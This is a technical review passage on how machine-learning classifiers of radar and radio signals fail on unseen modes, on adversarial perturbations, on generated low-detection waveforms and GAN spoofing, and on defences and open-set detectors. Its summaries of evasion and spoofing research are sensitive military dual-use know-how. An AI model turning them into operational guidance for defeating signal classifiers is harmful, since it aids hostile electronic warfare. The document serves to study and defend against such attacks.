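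Timing is still useful. Both paths also receive a virtual PRI, the interval between neighbouring pulses in a small group with similar frequency, width and direction. This interval is often a sum of several true PRIs, because some pulses go missing or land in another group. Adding the virtual PRI raised accuracy by 14 per cent, and in the test on unseen modes it worked better than three traditional ways of estimating the PRI. Those methods search for one dominant interval, and they fail when a radar varies its timing from pulse to pulse.

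Direction of arrival may explain part of the accuracy that carries over to signals outside the training range. A radar stays in place when it switches modes, so its direction is a good clue for sorting pulses over a few seconds. A classifier of radar types should not rely on direction, because the same type will later appear in other directions.

Improvements measured on familiar modes also shrank on unseen ones. Wu and colleagues added terms to the training loss that pull together the network's internal outputs for the same radar and push apart those for different radars. This gained 3 per cent in the first data set and 1 per cent in the second. The network chooses between the two paths by measuring how far a pulse sequence lies from the centres of the training classes, and uses the vote on single pulses when that distance exceeds a threshold. The team set the threshold by artificially shifting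 the internal outputs for some training pulses, so it depends on a guess about how unseen modes change those outputs.

Wu and colleagues found that accuracy rose with the number of radars when the modes were unseen, but fell when they were familiar. They explain the rise by noting that some radars change less between modes than others, so a larger random selection is more likely to include these easy ones. But it is equally more likely to include hard ones, and the expected average difficulty is the same. With three scenarios, the rise may reflect which radars were in the smaller groups.

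A new mode changes PRI, pulse width and frequency together, so the experiment can't show which change lowered accuracy. A team could find out by withholding one parameter range at a time. It might train on PRIs from 0.5 to 1.0 and from 1.5 to 2.0 milliseconds, test between 1.0 and 1.5 for interpolation and from 2.0 to 2.5 for extrapolation, and then do the same for pulse width and bandwidth. It should also withhold some combinations, such as long PRIs with short pulses, while keeping each value in the training data in other combinations. A classifier that passes every single-parameter test can still fail on the withheld combinations, and by the earlier arithmetic, unrecorded combinations may make up most of what the radar can send.

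## What changes when the adversary chooses the signals?

The earlier figure of 84 per cent reliability was calculated for a fixed mixture of signals, with 95 per cent accuracy inside the training range and 40 per cent outside it. An adversary who knows roughly where the training range ends can always transmit outside it, which lowers reliability on its signals to 40 per cent. That 40 per cent is an average over many unfamiliar signals. If the classifier recognises one of them only 5 per cent of the time, an adversary who finds that signal and keeps using it lowers reliability to 5 per cent.

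Average error weights each signal s by its probability π(s) in the operational profile, whereas maximum error depends only on the worst signal in the reachable set S:

E_avg = Σ_s π(s) [1 − a(s)], E_max = max_{s∈S} [1 − a(s)].

In the example, the classifier's probability of error averages 16 per cent across signals but is at least 95 per cent on the worst signal. An ordinary test estimates the average well but can easily miss the worst case. If the bad mode makes up one signal in a thousand, it changes average accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points, and a random test set of 1,000 signals has a 37 per cent chance of not containing it.

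A classifier can be much less accurate on one modulation than on average, even if it was trained on that modulation. The cumulant network built by Snoap and colleagues averaged about 92 per cent over eight modulations when its training and test signals came from different sets, but it scored only 62 per cent on 64-QAM, which was in the training data. An adversary able to use any of the eight would do best with 64-QAM.

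Overall reliability can also hide the damage. Suppose the adversary sends a tenth of all received signals, always in the mode the classifier recognises 5 per cent of the time, and reliability on the rest is 84 per cent. By the mixture formula, overall reliability is then 76 per cent, which looks like a modest decline even though the classifier misses 95 per cent of the hostile signals.

### What restrains the adversary

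Maximum error describes an adversary who knows everything about the classifier and loses nothing by changing its signal. A real one has to weigh the benefit against the cost. If V is the value of going unrecognised and C(s) is the loss in radar or link performance from using signal s, the adversary's best choice maximises

V [1 − a(s)] − C(s).

A radar's detection range grows with the fourth root of the energy it transmits, so a waveform that wastes half the energy shortens the range by 16 per cent, and one that wastes 90 per cent shortens it by 44 per cent. A radar crew might accept the smaller loss to surprise an aircraft, but not the larger one.

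Limited knowledge of the classifier also restrains the adversary. In image recognition, an attacker can often submit pictures to a classifier and see its outputs. Adesina, Hsieh and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning in Wireless Communications using RF Data*, point out that a wireless adversary can't query the classifier this way and has to infer its outputs from what the defender does next. Any signals the adversary collects to train a copy of the classifier also arrive over a different path from the defender's.

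If the reactions are clear, however, the adversary needs few of them. Suppose it sends a mode five times and can see each time whether the defender recognised it. A mode that the classifier recognises 5 per cent of the time will go unrecognised all five times with probability 0.95⁵, or 77 per cent. For a mode recognised 40 per cent of the time, the probability is 0.6⁵, or 8 per cent. But reactions are hard to read, because an aircraft may turn away for many reasons. Trying out a reserve mode also gives the defender a chance to record it.

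### Small changes to a familiar signal

Some adversaries keep their usual signal x and add a weak perturbation r designed to change the classifier's answer. The most efficient perturbation solves

min ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) ≠ f(x),

where f is the classifier's answer and ‖r‖₂² is the energy of the perturbation.

In *Adversarial Attacks on Deep-Learning Based Radio Signal Classification*, Sadeghi and Larsson (2018) attacked a convolutional network trained on the simulated RadioML 2016.10A set. When the attacker had full knowledge of the network and of each signal, a perturbation no stronger than the background noise made the network misclassify every signal at all three SNRs they examined. They also designed a universal perturbation, a fixed pattern that can be added to any signal. At a tenth of the signal's power, it halved accuracy and did far more damage than random noise of equal power.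 A pattern designed against a substitute network and shifted randomly in time worked about as well as one designed with full knowledge.

Flowers, Buehrer and Headley (2019), in *Evaluating Adversarial Evasion Attacks in the Context of Wireless Communications*, note that the attack through a substitute network still assumed access to the whole training set. They also object that Sadeghi and Larsson added the perturbations directly to the classifier's input, as if the adversary had already broken into the receiver. They simulated a transmitter that adds the perturbation to its own signal, which is then subject to noise and to errors in tuning and timing, but they still assumed that the adversary had full knowledge of the classifier's network.

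Each of these effects helped the defender. When the receiver cut the signal into examples four samples late, accuracy rose by as much as 20 per cent. A frequency error of a thousandth of the sampling rate raised it by about 10 per cent. The attack still worked, but the perturbation also disturbs the message, so the adversary had to transmit with more power. For BPSK, the transmitter needed about 2 decibels more, or 1.6 times as much power, to keep its bit error rate unchanged. An eavesdropper with a clean signal then nearly always got the modulation wrong, while one receiving at an SNR of 10 decibels was still right 20 per cent of the time. The transmitter needed about 4 decibels more power, or 2.5 times as much, to bring accuracy close to zero more generally.

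Denser modulations constrained the attack more. With 16-QAM, the two strongest perturbations corrupted about 16 and 25 per cent of the message bits even without noise, so they could harm the intended receiver more than the eavesdropper. This supports the earlier argument by Wong and colleagues that the need to preserve the message limits the perturbation, though BPSK leaves an attacker considerable freedom.

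The study also qualifies the advice to use longer signals. Flowers and colleagues compared networks with inputs of 128, 256 and 512 samples. The 512-sample network was the most accurate when perturbations were extremely weak, but the least accurate once they exceeded about 3 per cent of the signal's energy. A longer input also gives the attacker more samples to alter.

How much the attacker must know is a separate question. *Application of adversarial machine learning in protocol and modulation misclassification* (Krunz, Zhang and Ditzler, 2022) trained a network to distinguish simulated Wi-Fi, LTE and 5G signals, then attacked it while varying how much the attacker knew. The table gives the network's accuracy at three perturbation strengths.

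| What the attacker does not know | Weak | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (full knowledge) | 62% | 29% | 11% |
| The random starting weights | 63% | 32% | 16% |
| The number of filters per layer | 84% | 50% | 21% |
| The number of layers | 83% | 48% | 20% |
| The type of network | 84% | 59% | 42% |
| The defender's training data | 86% | 47% | 33% |
| Comparison: perturbation not aimed at the network | 92% | 91% | 91% |

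Secrecy protects the defender well against weak perturbations but poorly against strong ones. Even when the attacker used the wrong type of network, accuracy fell to 42 per cent, not far above the 33 per cent expected from guessing. But Krunz and colleagues assumed that the perturbation reached the defender essentially unchanged, so accuracy would probably fall less over a real path.

### Waveforms designed to blend in

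An adversary can also replace its waveform altogether. The simplest way is to switch to an existing mode that the classifier handles badly, which requires knowledge of the classifier's weak points but no machine learning. Designing a new waveform is more ambitious. Ziemann and Metzler (2024) did this for radar pulses with a low probability of detection (LPD) in *Adaptive LPD Radar Waveform Design with Generative Deep Learning*.

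The pulses came from a generative adversarial network, in which a generator network produces signals and a critic network learns to tell them from real ones. The real signals were 24 kinds of communications signal from RadioML 2018, which represented the radio background. Training used recordings of this background but no information about the detector that would later be used to look for the pulses.

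Ziemann and Metzler trained that detector on 8,800 labelled examples of each waveform, including the generated ones. At a false alarm rate of 1 per cent, it detected every standard radar waveform more than 95 per cent of the time, except minimum-shift keying, which it detected 70 per cent of the time. It detected the generated waveforms 19.5 per cent of the time. All the radar signals in this simulation were weak, with an SNR of at most 0 decibels.

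A detector based on cyclostationary features, the kind that made Snoap's network immune to frequency offsets, did much worse. At low false alarm rates, it detected each waveform less often than random guessing would. The communications signals in the background also have strong cyclic features, so these features no longer distinguish a radar from the background.

A pulse that blends in is useless to the adversary if the radar can't measure with it. Radar engineers judge this by the ambiguity function,

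A(τ, F) = ∫ s(t) s*(t − τ) exp(j2πFt) dt,

which describes how strongly a pulse s matches a copy of itself delayed by τ and shifted in frequency by F. (The star marks the complex conjugate.) A good pulse matches only when both are near zero, because each delay corresponds to a range and each frequency shift to a speed. Ziemann and Metzler added a penalty for false matches to the generator's training. A heavier penalty improved the measurements and made the pulses easier to detect, but every version remained harder to detect than the standard waveforms and measured about as well or better.

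The adversary gave up little radar performance in this simulation, but it needed more capable hardware. In weak backgrounds, the generated pulses occupied an average of 43 per cent of the sampling rate, compared with 4 per cent for standard pulses. Plain random noise was also harder to detect in those backgrounds, where the detector found the generated pulses 13 per cent of the time and noise waveforms almost never.

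These results concern detection, which comes before classification. A classifier can't label a pulse that the receiver missed, so accuracy measured only on detected pulses leaves out the adversary's most successful evasions.

### Imitating another transmitter

A spoofing adversary wants the classifier to mistake its signal for someone else's. In *Generative Adversarial Network in the Air*, Shi, Davaslioglu and Sagduyu (2020) simulated a receiver whose neural network decides whether a short transmission came from a particular legitimate transmitter. The network uses that transmitter's hardware traits and the traits of the path between it and the receiver.

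The network accepted signals from an unrelated transmitter as legitimate 7.8 per cent of the time. Recording the legitimate signal and replaying it succeeded 36.2 per cent of the time. A replay preserves part of the original pattern but adds the effects of the adversary's own path and equipment. The strongest attack used a generative adversarial network and succeeded 76.2 per cent of the time when the adversary had one antenna, 88.6 per cent with two and 100 per cent with four. Adding antennas to the defender's receiver reduced the success rate.

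The adversary did not need to know the modulation, the legitimate transmitter's hardware or its path to the defender. It did need its own receiver for training, ideally close to the defender so that signals reached both along similar paths. Shi and colleagues report that the attack still outperformed replay when this receiver was far away. In military use, placing a receiver near the defender could be the hardest part of the attack, particularly if the defender is an aircraft.

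A defender should also trust an accepted signal less when the attack succeeds more often. Suppose the classifier accepts 95 per cent of genuine signals, and genuine and false signals are equally common. The probability that an accepted signal is genuine is then 92 per cent if the false signals come from unrelated transmitters, 72 per cent if they are replayed, and 55 per cent if they come from the single-antenna generative attack.

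### Signals that more labels cannot separate

A defender who obtains examples of the adversary's new signals would normally label them and retrain. Hazra and Harshan (2026), in *Cooperative Mitigation against Learning-Based Reactive Jammers*, tested whether this works when the signals are designed to resemble ordinary ones. Their study reverses the roles, so the adversary is a jammer that runs the classifiers and the friendly side designs the signals.

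The jammer blocks a victim's frequency and watches the neighbouring ones in case the victim moves. To escape, the victim shares a nearby helper's frequency, and together they keep the energy there close to normal. The helper normally sends each symbol with an energy of 1. In the version that Hazra and Harshan tested with real radios, each of the victim's bits takes two time slots. For a 1, the victim adds a weak signal of energy 1 − α to the helper's α in the first slot, and the helper sends at energy 1 in the second. For a 0, the helper sends alone, first at energy α and then at 2 − α. In both cases the total energy over the two slots is 2, the same as without the scheme. With α at 0.9901, the helper's energy stays within about 1 per cent of normal.

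Hazra and Harshan recorded transmissions indoors with three software-defined radios less than a metre apart and gave the measured energies to four classifiers. The jammer had no examples of the scheme, so it trained three of the classifiers on substitutes, such as other modulations and weaker signals, and the fourth on normal signals alone. Accuracy was between 56 and 60 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. In a further test with labelled recordings of the scheme itself, the convolutional network improved slightly, but all the classifiers that used the labels stayed near chance.

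The overlap between the two kinds of signal can explain this. Let p₀(x) and p₁(x) be the probability distributions of the measurements without and with the scheme. Their total variation distance,

V = ½ ∫ |p₀(x) − p₁(x)| dx,

is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap at all. When both cases are equally common, no classifier can have an accuracy above

(1 + V) / 2.

If V is 0.1, the limit is 55 per cent. More labelled examples help a classifier approach the limit but can't raise it, because V depends only on the signals and on what the receiver measures. V determines the ceiling A_max in the learning curve.

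In the jamming experiment, the SNR of 30 decibels at the jammer suggests that noise alone makes the measured energy of a normal symbol vary by about 4 per cent. A 1 per cent shift is small compared with this variation, so a classifier using a single symbol could detect it with an accuracy of about 55 per cent at best. The classifiers did a little better, perhaps because the victim and the helper transmit together in some slots. Their waves then partly reinforce or cancel each other, which can change the received energy by much more than 1 per cent.

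But four classifiers that fail do not prove that every classifier must. These four used only energies, while plots of the full I/Q samples showed visible distortion when both radios transmitted. A classifier given those samples would face different distributions, possibly with a larger V. A longer observation can help too. If D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence per measurement, a measure of how much the distributions differ, then n independent measurements satisfy

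V_n ≤ √(nD / 2).

With D at 0.0002, a hundred measurements give V of at most 0.1, whereas for ten thousand the formula no longer imposes any limit.

Ziemann and Metzler's radar waveforms look similar at first but turned out to be separable. With 8,800 labelled examples, the detector found an average of 24 per cent of the generated pulses. With ten times as many examples it found 70 per cent, and with a hundred times as many, 81 per cent. If false alarms stayed near 1 per cent, V must have been at least 0.8, so the distributions were still far apart even though the generator had learned to fool its critic. A defender would find this hard to exploit because it would need 88,000 labelled pulses of a kind that its receiver mostly misses.

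*The Source Identification Game* (Barni and Tondi, 2013) formally describes signals that no amount of training data can separate. A defender knows the exact distribution P_X of a source X and must decide whether a sequence of n symbols came from X. The adversary starts with a sequence from another source, Y, and may distort it by at most Δ per symbol on average. The defender may look only at how often each symbol occurs and must keep the probability of rejecting a genuine sequence below 2^(−λn), where λ is a chosen constant.

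For long sequences, the defender has one best rule whatever the adversary does. If P_z is the observed frequency distribution, it accepts the sequence when

Σ_k P_z(k) log₂ [P_z(k) / P_X(k)] < λ,

apart from a small correction that vanishes as n grows. The adversary's best reply is to make this sum as small as the distortion limit permits. If it can get below λ, the defender accepts the false sequence however long it is. As λ approaches zero, the condition becomes simple: the adversary wins if the least average distortion that turns P_Y into P_X is no more than Δ.

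Suppose X produces equal numbers of ones and zeros, while Y produces 40 per cent ones. Changing a tenth of Y's symbols makes the frequencies match, so an adversary allowed to change that many succeeds, even though the defender knows P_X perfectly, which is the most that unlimited labelled data could provide. For a radar, Δ corresponds to how far the waveform can change before the radar stops doing its job. A real defender can also use the order of the symbols and the signal's direction or location.

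### Are such attacks practical?

The measured successes come mostly from simulations with assumptions generous to the attacker. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a report from the US research organisation RAND, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues conclude that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to the US Department of Defense than academic research implies. Their reasons are that the attacker needs to know a lot about the target, that many proposed attacks cannot feasibly reach it, and that cheaper methods without machine learning often work better. They add that combining several kinds of sensor reduces the risk further.

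Their own image experiment supports only part of this. An attack with full knowledge reduced a classifier's accuracy from 73 per cent to 8 per cent. When the attacker had neither the training data nor the right network design, accuracy still fell to 18 per cent, so the attacker's lack of knowledge protected the classifier very little. However, the attack altered the images digitally, which is much easier than altering what a camera sees.

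The argument that perturbations are hard to deliver to a radio classifier is strong when the attacker needs access to the receiver's software, as in Sadeghi and Larsson's study. It is weaker when the adversary controls the transmitter, because the receiver is designed to pick up what that transmitter sends. Simulations by Flowers and colleagues suggest that the signal path makes perturbations less effective and harder to use but does not stop them.

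The availability of cheaper methods should not reassure anyone estimating a classifier's reliability, because one of those methods is switching to an unrecorded mode, which requires no knowledge of the network. RAND's conclusion is a good reason to worry less about finely tuned perturbations and more about ordinary changes of waveform. The report leaves decoys and other deception for future work, so it has little bearing on spoofing.

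### Training for the worst case

Adversarial training replaces each training signal with the worst nearby version of it:

min_θ E[ max_{‖r‖≤ε} L(f_θ(x + r), y) ].

Here θ is the network's weights, L is the loss, y is the correct class and ε is the largest perturbation the designers want the network to withstand. In practice, developers approximate the inner maximum and often mix perturbed signals with ordinary ones.

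Krunz and colleagues retrained a modulation classifier on equal numbers of original and perturbed signals. Accuracy improved under perturbations as strong as those used in training and under some weaker ones, but it fell under the weakest. The researchers suggest that the perturbed signals kept the network from learning the precise relation between signals and labels. The network did best when the training perturbations were as strong as the attack, but an adversary has no reason to reveal the attack's strength.

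This experiment gave the defender an advantage because the attacker designed its perturbations against the original network and had no access to the retrained one. An adaptive adversary would look for weaknesses in the retrained network. Krunz and colleagues also warn that the training may not work as well against other types of attack. A defender can at least concentrate on plausible perturbations and give less attention to those that ruin the adversary's own message. Flowers and colleagues suggest using bit error rates to choose the training examples.

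Distributionally robust training deals with larger changes. It prepares for the worst distribution Q in a chosen set U rather than the worst small perturbation:

min_θ max_{Q∈U} E_Q[ L(f_θ(x), y) ].

In a simple version, the developers divide the training data into groups, such as radar modes, and let U contain every possible mixture of these groups. The worst mixture consists entirely of the group with the highest loss, so training keeps giving more weight to whichever group the network classifies worst.

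Suppose one mode makes up 90 per cent of the recordings and another 10 per cent. Ordinary training gives 98 per cent accuracy on the common mode and 50 per cent on the rare one, while robust training gives 90 per cent on both. On a test set that matches the recordings, robust training lowers accuracy from 93 to 90 per cent. But if the adversary can choose either mode, robust training raises worst-case accuracy from 50 to 90 per cent. The robust classifier is more accurate overall once the rare mode makes up more than a sixth of the signals.

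Robust training can make better use of the existing training data by giving some groups more weight, but it cannot cover groups that the data lack. A reserve mode with no recordings has no loss to measure, so developers would have to simulate it or include it in U by some other assumption.

Zhang and colleagues at RAND also considered keeping spare networks. The defender divides its training data into parts, trains a separate network on each, uses one and replaces it if an opponent steals its weights. They found that this generally hurts the defender more than it helps, because networks trained on less data are weaker and easier to attack. On the farm learning curve for ten classes, dividing the recordings into ten parts would lower accuracy by about 12.5 points.

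### Rejecting doubtful signals

A classifier can also reject a signal instead of labeling it. In *Countermeasures Against Adversarial Examples in Radio Signal Classification*, Zhang, Lambotharan and colleagues (2024) passed the outputs of a network's last layer to a second classifier, which scored every class. If the highest score fell below a threshold, the system rejected the signal. Small perturbations of the input grow as they pass through the layers, so their effects are easier to detect in the last layer's outputs.

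The team also made the network less confident by adding random noise to the signals during training and using label smoothing, which sets the target for the right class slightly below 1. With 11 classes, they set the target to 0.91 for the right class and 0.009 for each of the others. In their tests, the attacker knew the whole system, including the threshold, and had to produce a wrong answer that scored high enough to pass it. The defence still outperformed the unprotected network, and the attacker needed much more power for the same effect.

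The team set the threshold so that the system rejected 10 per cent of the unaltered signals that it would otherwise have classified correctly. At that setting, a classifier with 95 per cent accuracy would drop to 85.5 per cent if rejections count as errors. The value of a rejection depends on what the adversary wants. Rejection defeats a spoofer who needs the signal to be accepted, and it warns an operator that something is wrong. But an adversary who only wants to keep a radar from being identified succeeds whether the classifier rejects its signal or mislabels it. Rejecting entirely new signals is a harder problem than rejecting altered versions of familiar ones.

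Flowers and colleagues propose another check, which relies on perturbations being fragile. The receiver can classify the same signal several times with slightly different timing and tuning. An ordinary signal should get the same answer each time, but a perturbed one may not. This takes more computing, so a small receiver would have to monitor less of the spectrum.

### How fast the defender can respond

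All these defences prepare a classifier before it meets the adversary, but some signals will still defeat it. How long those signals keep working then matters. Zhang and colleagues at RAND compare this with the Second World War, when both sides kept finding ways to defeat each other's radio and radar equipment. The advantage went to the side that was quicker to notice a failure, withdraw the equipment and issue a replacement.

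They divide the response to an attack on an AI system into stages. The time needed to notice the problem varies widely with luck, statistical alerts and how often people check the system's answers. Developing a software patch, a countermeasure or new tactics takes days to weeks. Distributing the software takes hours, but training personnel takes weeks. Even the hope of updating the F-35's mission data within hours would be too slow for an engagement, since a missile that averages 1,000 metres per second covers 30 kilometres in 30 seconds.

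The first crews to meet a reserve mode must therefore rely on what the classifier has already learned. Their recordings may protect later crews, and Zhang and colleagues consider updating a model against a specific attack often trivial once someone has detected it. But an adversary with several unrecorded modes can switch to another as soon as the first stops working. If it has six in reserve and the defender needs two weeks to deal with each, the adversary could spend twelve weeks using modes that are missing from the classifier's training data.

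## Can a classifier recognise signals unlike its training data?

If an opponent can keep producing unrecorded modes, it helps to know when a signal is unfamiliar, because the operator can then turn to other sensors and analysts can examine that recording first. With a threat library, a signal is known to be unfamiliar when it matches no entry. To get the same warning from a neural network, engineers add an out-of-distribution (OOD) detector, which calculates a score s(x) for each signal x and rejects the signal if the score exceeds a threshold.

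### Scores for unfamiliar signals

The simplest detector relies on the network's own confidence:

s(x) = 1 − max_k p(k).

It rejects signals for which no class gets a high softmax score. But softmax depends only on the differences between the outputs. Outputs of 4, 2 and 1 give a top score of 0.84, and so do outputs of 2, 0 and −1, although the second signal excites the network much less. The energy score keeps this information:

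s(x) = −T log Σ_k exp(z_k / T).

When T is 1, its usual value, the energy is −4.17 for the first signal and −2.17 for the second, so the second counts as less familiar. Mondal and Sundaramoorthi (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors for Open-Set RF Fingerprinting*, prefer energy because it separates familiar from unfamiliar signals better in practice.

Other detectors use the features f, the list of numbers that the last layer turns into class outputs. The Mahalanobis detector finds the average features μ_k of each class and a covariance matrix Σ, which describes how the features vary within classes. Its score is the squared distance to the nearest class, measured in units of that normal variation:

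s(x) = min_k (f − μ_k)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ_k).

This treats each class as a single cloud of points. A radar with three modes may form three clouds, and a Gaussian mixture can represent them separately:

s(x) = −log Σ_m w_m N(f; μ_m, Σ_m).

Here N is the normal density of cloud m, and w_m is that cloud's share of the training signals.

The earlier example of radars A and B shows how much the choice of score can matter. The network relied on frequency, and B had transmitted at 9.3 GHz in training. When A transmitted at 9.4 GHz, the network gave its pulses a score of 0.998 for B, so a softmax detector would accept them. If A's output stays at 0, the energy is −3.05 for B's own pulses and −6.00 for A's pulses at 9.4 GHz, so by this score A's pulses look more familiar than B's. But a Mahalanobis detector would reject A's pulses if frequencies within each class have a standard deviation of 0.02 GHz, because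 the pulses would then lie five standard deviations from the nearest class.

An autoencoder ignores the classes. It compresses a signal into a few numbers and tries to rebuild it as x̂, and the score is the reconstruction error,

s(x) = ‖x − x̂‖².

Engineers train it only on known signals, hoping that it will rebuild other signals badly.

OpenMax adds an "unknown" class to the softmax. Gao, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Domain Supervised Contrastive Learning for UAV Radio-Frequency Open-Set Recognition*, use a version of it to recognise drones. For each class k, the method averages the network's outputs over correctly classified training signals and measures how far each signal lies from that average. It then fits a Weibull distribution, a standard model for extreme values, to the largest distances:

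F_k(d) = 1 − exp(−((d − a_k)/b_k)^(c_k)).

If F_k(d) is near 1, the new signal lies further out than almost all of those extreme cases. OpenMax reduces the highest outputs accordingly and gives what it removes to the unknown class:

z′_k = z_k (1 − w_k F_k(d_k)), z_unknown = Σ_k (z_k − z′_k).

The weight w_k is 1 for the top class and smaller for lower-ranked ones. Suppose the outputs are 4, 2 and 1, F is 0.9 for the top class, and the other two outputs stay the same. The top output drops from 4 to 0.4, the difference of 3.6 goes to the unknown class, and softmax gives the unknown class a score of 0.76.

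### Measuring a detector

The usual summary of a detector's performance is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This curve plots the detection rate against the false alarm rate at every threshold. Apart from ties, the AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen unknown signal scores higher than a randomly chosen known one. It is 0.5 for random scores and 1 for perfect separation.

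A detector with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms, so researchers often also report the false alarm rate at 95 per cent detection (FPR95). This is the share of known signals the detector rejects when its threshold is set to catch 95 per cent of unknown ones. Some papers instead fix the share of known signals accepted and count how many unknown ones get through. *Cross-Receiver Open-Set Radio Frequency Fingerprinting via Structure-First Adaptation* (2026) does this at 90 per cent acceptance. It also uses the open-set classification rate (OSCR), in which an accepted signal counts only if the classifier then identifies it correctly.

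Each of these false alarm measures sets the threshold using the test signals, which a defender won't have beforehand. *Cross-Receiver Open-Set Radio Frequency Fingerprinting via Structure-First Adaptation* therefore also reports errors at a threshold set on known signals from the original conditions. The two thresholds can give very different error rates. If the scores of known signals follow a normal distribution, a threshold that rejects 5 per cent of them will reject 26 per cent once a change of receiver or weather raises every score by one standard deviation.

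When unknown signals are rare, even a small false alarm rate can make most alarms false. Suppose 1 per cent of signals are unknown, and a detector catches 95 per cent of them with a false alarm rate of 5 per cent. Among 10,000 signals, it flags 95 of the 100 unknown ones and 495 of the 9,900 known ones. Only 95 of its 590 alarms, or 16 per cent, are correct. For half of the alarms to be correct, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 per cent.

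The same detector's alarms are more often correct when an opponent starts using its reserve modes, because more of the signals are then unknown. If 30 per cent of signals are unknown, 89 per cent of alarms are correct. Crews who learned to ignore the alarm in peacetime may still ignore it when most alarms are correct.

A receiver could wait to raise an alarm until it has rejected three pulses in a row from the same radar. If errors were independent, this would cut the false alarm rate from 5 per cent to about 0.01 per cent, and the detection rate only from 95 to 86 per cent. But errors on pulses from one radar are rarely independent. For example, the receiver may reject every pulse from a known radar with a worn transmitter.

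*Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) compares these scores on large image collections, and the table gives its AUROC and FPR95 results. The first set of unknown images, SSB-Hard, contains objects that resemble the known classes, and the second contains surface textures.

| Detector | Similar objects | Textures | Average of five sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax score | 0.72, 74% | 0.82, 61% | 0.82, 57% |
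| Energy | 0.72, 77% | 0.89, 46% | 0.84, 50% |
| OpenMax | 0.71, 77% | 0.88, 40% | 0.83, 48% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.49, 92% | 0.90, 43% | 0.67, 72% |

Of the four detectors, the Mahalanobis detector has the highest AUROC on textures but does no better than chance on similar objects, so a developer who tested only with textures would have chosen the worst detector for the harder task. Even on textures, all four have false-alarm rates far above the 5 per cent in the base-rate example.

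### An unknown base station

Mondal and Sundaramoorthi tested detectors on POWDER, a set of 4G signals from four base stations in Salt Lake City. All four stations used the same model of radio, and one fixed receiver recorded their signals on two days. The researchers trained a network on three stations, treating each station on each day as a separate class, and held out the fourth station as the unknown transmitter.

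They used three detectors that adjust the features before calculating the energy. The simplest, ReAct, caps each feature at a threshold φ, because unfamiliar inputs often produce a few abnormally large values that make the network look confident. VRA also sets small values to zero, and PLF applies a more flexible curve with seven parameters.

These parameters normally have to be tuned with examples of unknown signals. Mondal and Sundaramoorthi used known signals instead. They removed two of the six known classes and trained a network on the other four. They repeated this for six splits and chose the parameters that best detected the removed classes as unknown across all six. The table shows AUROC and FPR95 for the held-out station.

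| Detector | Day 1 | Day 2 | Both days |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 0.93, 30% | 0.50, 69% | 0.86, 54% |
| VRA | 0.95, 13% | 0.70, 57% | 0.91, 37% |
| PLF | 0.93, 17% | 0.76, 58% | 0.90, 33% |

The combined AUROC is close to the first day's because that day supplied five sixths of the held-out station's recordings. If the two days were weighted equally, VRA's AUROC would be 0.82. On the second day, VRA would have to reject 57 per cent of the known stations' signals to catch 95 per cent of the held-out station's, and an adversary who could choose the conditions would choose that day's.

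Tuning a detector on real unknown signals sometimes made it worse. When the researchers tuned PLF on the held-out station's signals from the second day and tested it on those from the first, the AUROC was 0.45, and the detector had to reject 99.5 per cent of known signals to catch 95 per cent of unknown ones. PLF did much better on the same test when it was tuned only on known classes. A defender who tunes a detector on a few captured examples of an opponent's new signal could therefore make it worse at detecting the next one.

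The unknown station had similar hardware and a similar waveform to the known ones, but it stood in a different place. The detectors may have responded partly to its signal path, as fingerprinting networks often do. Putting an unknown station where a known one had stood would be a harder test.

An autoencoder did slightly worse than chance at detecting the unknown station, with an AUROC of 0.47. It had learned to rebuild 4G signals in general, and the unknown station also sent 4G signals. The small hardware differences between radios probably add very little to the reconstruction error.

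### Unknown drones and modulations

Gao and colleagues used DroneRFa, a public collection of signals from 24 drones and flight controllers, plus background noise. They trained on 20 classes and held out five as unknowns. To prepare OpenMax for unknown signals, they trained a generator to imitate the known classes and labelled the imitations that their classifier got wrong as unknown. They then retrained only the classifier's last layer, because retraining the whole network made the imitations too easy to distinguish from real signals.

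The system classified 95.1 per cent of known signals correctly and rejected 96.1 per cent of unknown ones. It rejected about 98 per cent of signals from the unknown DJI Phantom 3, although the related Phantom 4 Pro was a known class, and about 99 per cent from the unknown Skydroid T10 controller, although the T12 was known. It did worst on the VBar controller, rejecting 90 per cent of its signals, so a shared brand name is a poor guide to how similar two signals are.

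Gao and colleagues used strong signals, recorded indoors at 5 metres or outdoors at short range. They left out recordings from greater distances because some contained little or no signal. They also removed quiet stretches from each recording before cutting it into 3-millisecond examples. Without this step, the system rejected only 65 per cent of unknown signals. Some of these failures may have been harmless, because drones transmit in bursts and an example taken between bursts contains only background noise, which was one of the known classes.

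The published percentages are consistent with a test on about 1,250 unknown and 4,800 known signals, in which the system wrongly rejected about 230 of the known ones, a false alarm rate of 4.8 per cent. Because a fifth of the test signals were unknown, 84 per cent of rejections were correct. If only 1 per cent of signals at an airport came from unfamiliar drones, about 17 per cent of the same system's rejections would be correct.

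Five unknown classes are too few to show how much the result depends on which classes are missing. *PRISM-AMC* (2026) holds out each of 11 modulations in the MIGOU data set in turn. Its detector runs each signal through the network 50 times, switching off a random part of the network each time, and uses the disagreement between the M answers as the score. A common measure of this disagreement is

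s(x) = H((1/M) Σ_m p_m) − (1/M) Σ_m H(p_m),

where p_m is the list of class scores from run m, and H is entropy, which is zero when one class has all the probability and largest when all classes have equal shares. If every run is equally undecided, s is zero. If half the runs are certain of one class and half are certain of another, s is high.

The average AUROC was 0.70, but few of the results were near that average. The detector separated BPSK, four-level amplitude modulation, 8-PSK and 64-QAM from the known classes with AUROCs of 0.92 to 0.97. For wideband FM, Gaussian frequency-shift keying, 16-QAM and two forms of analogue AM, AUROCs were 0.48 to 0.54, close to chance. Although 16-QAM and 64-QAM are similar, the detector detected 64-QAM when 16-QAM was among the known classes but missed 16-QAM when 64-QAM was known. An adversary free to choose among the 11 classes would have five that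 the detector could barely distinguish from known ones.

### Radar evidence

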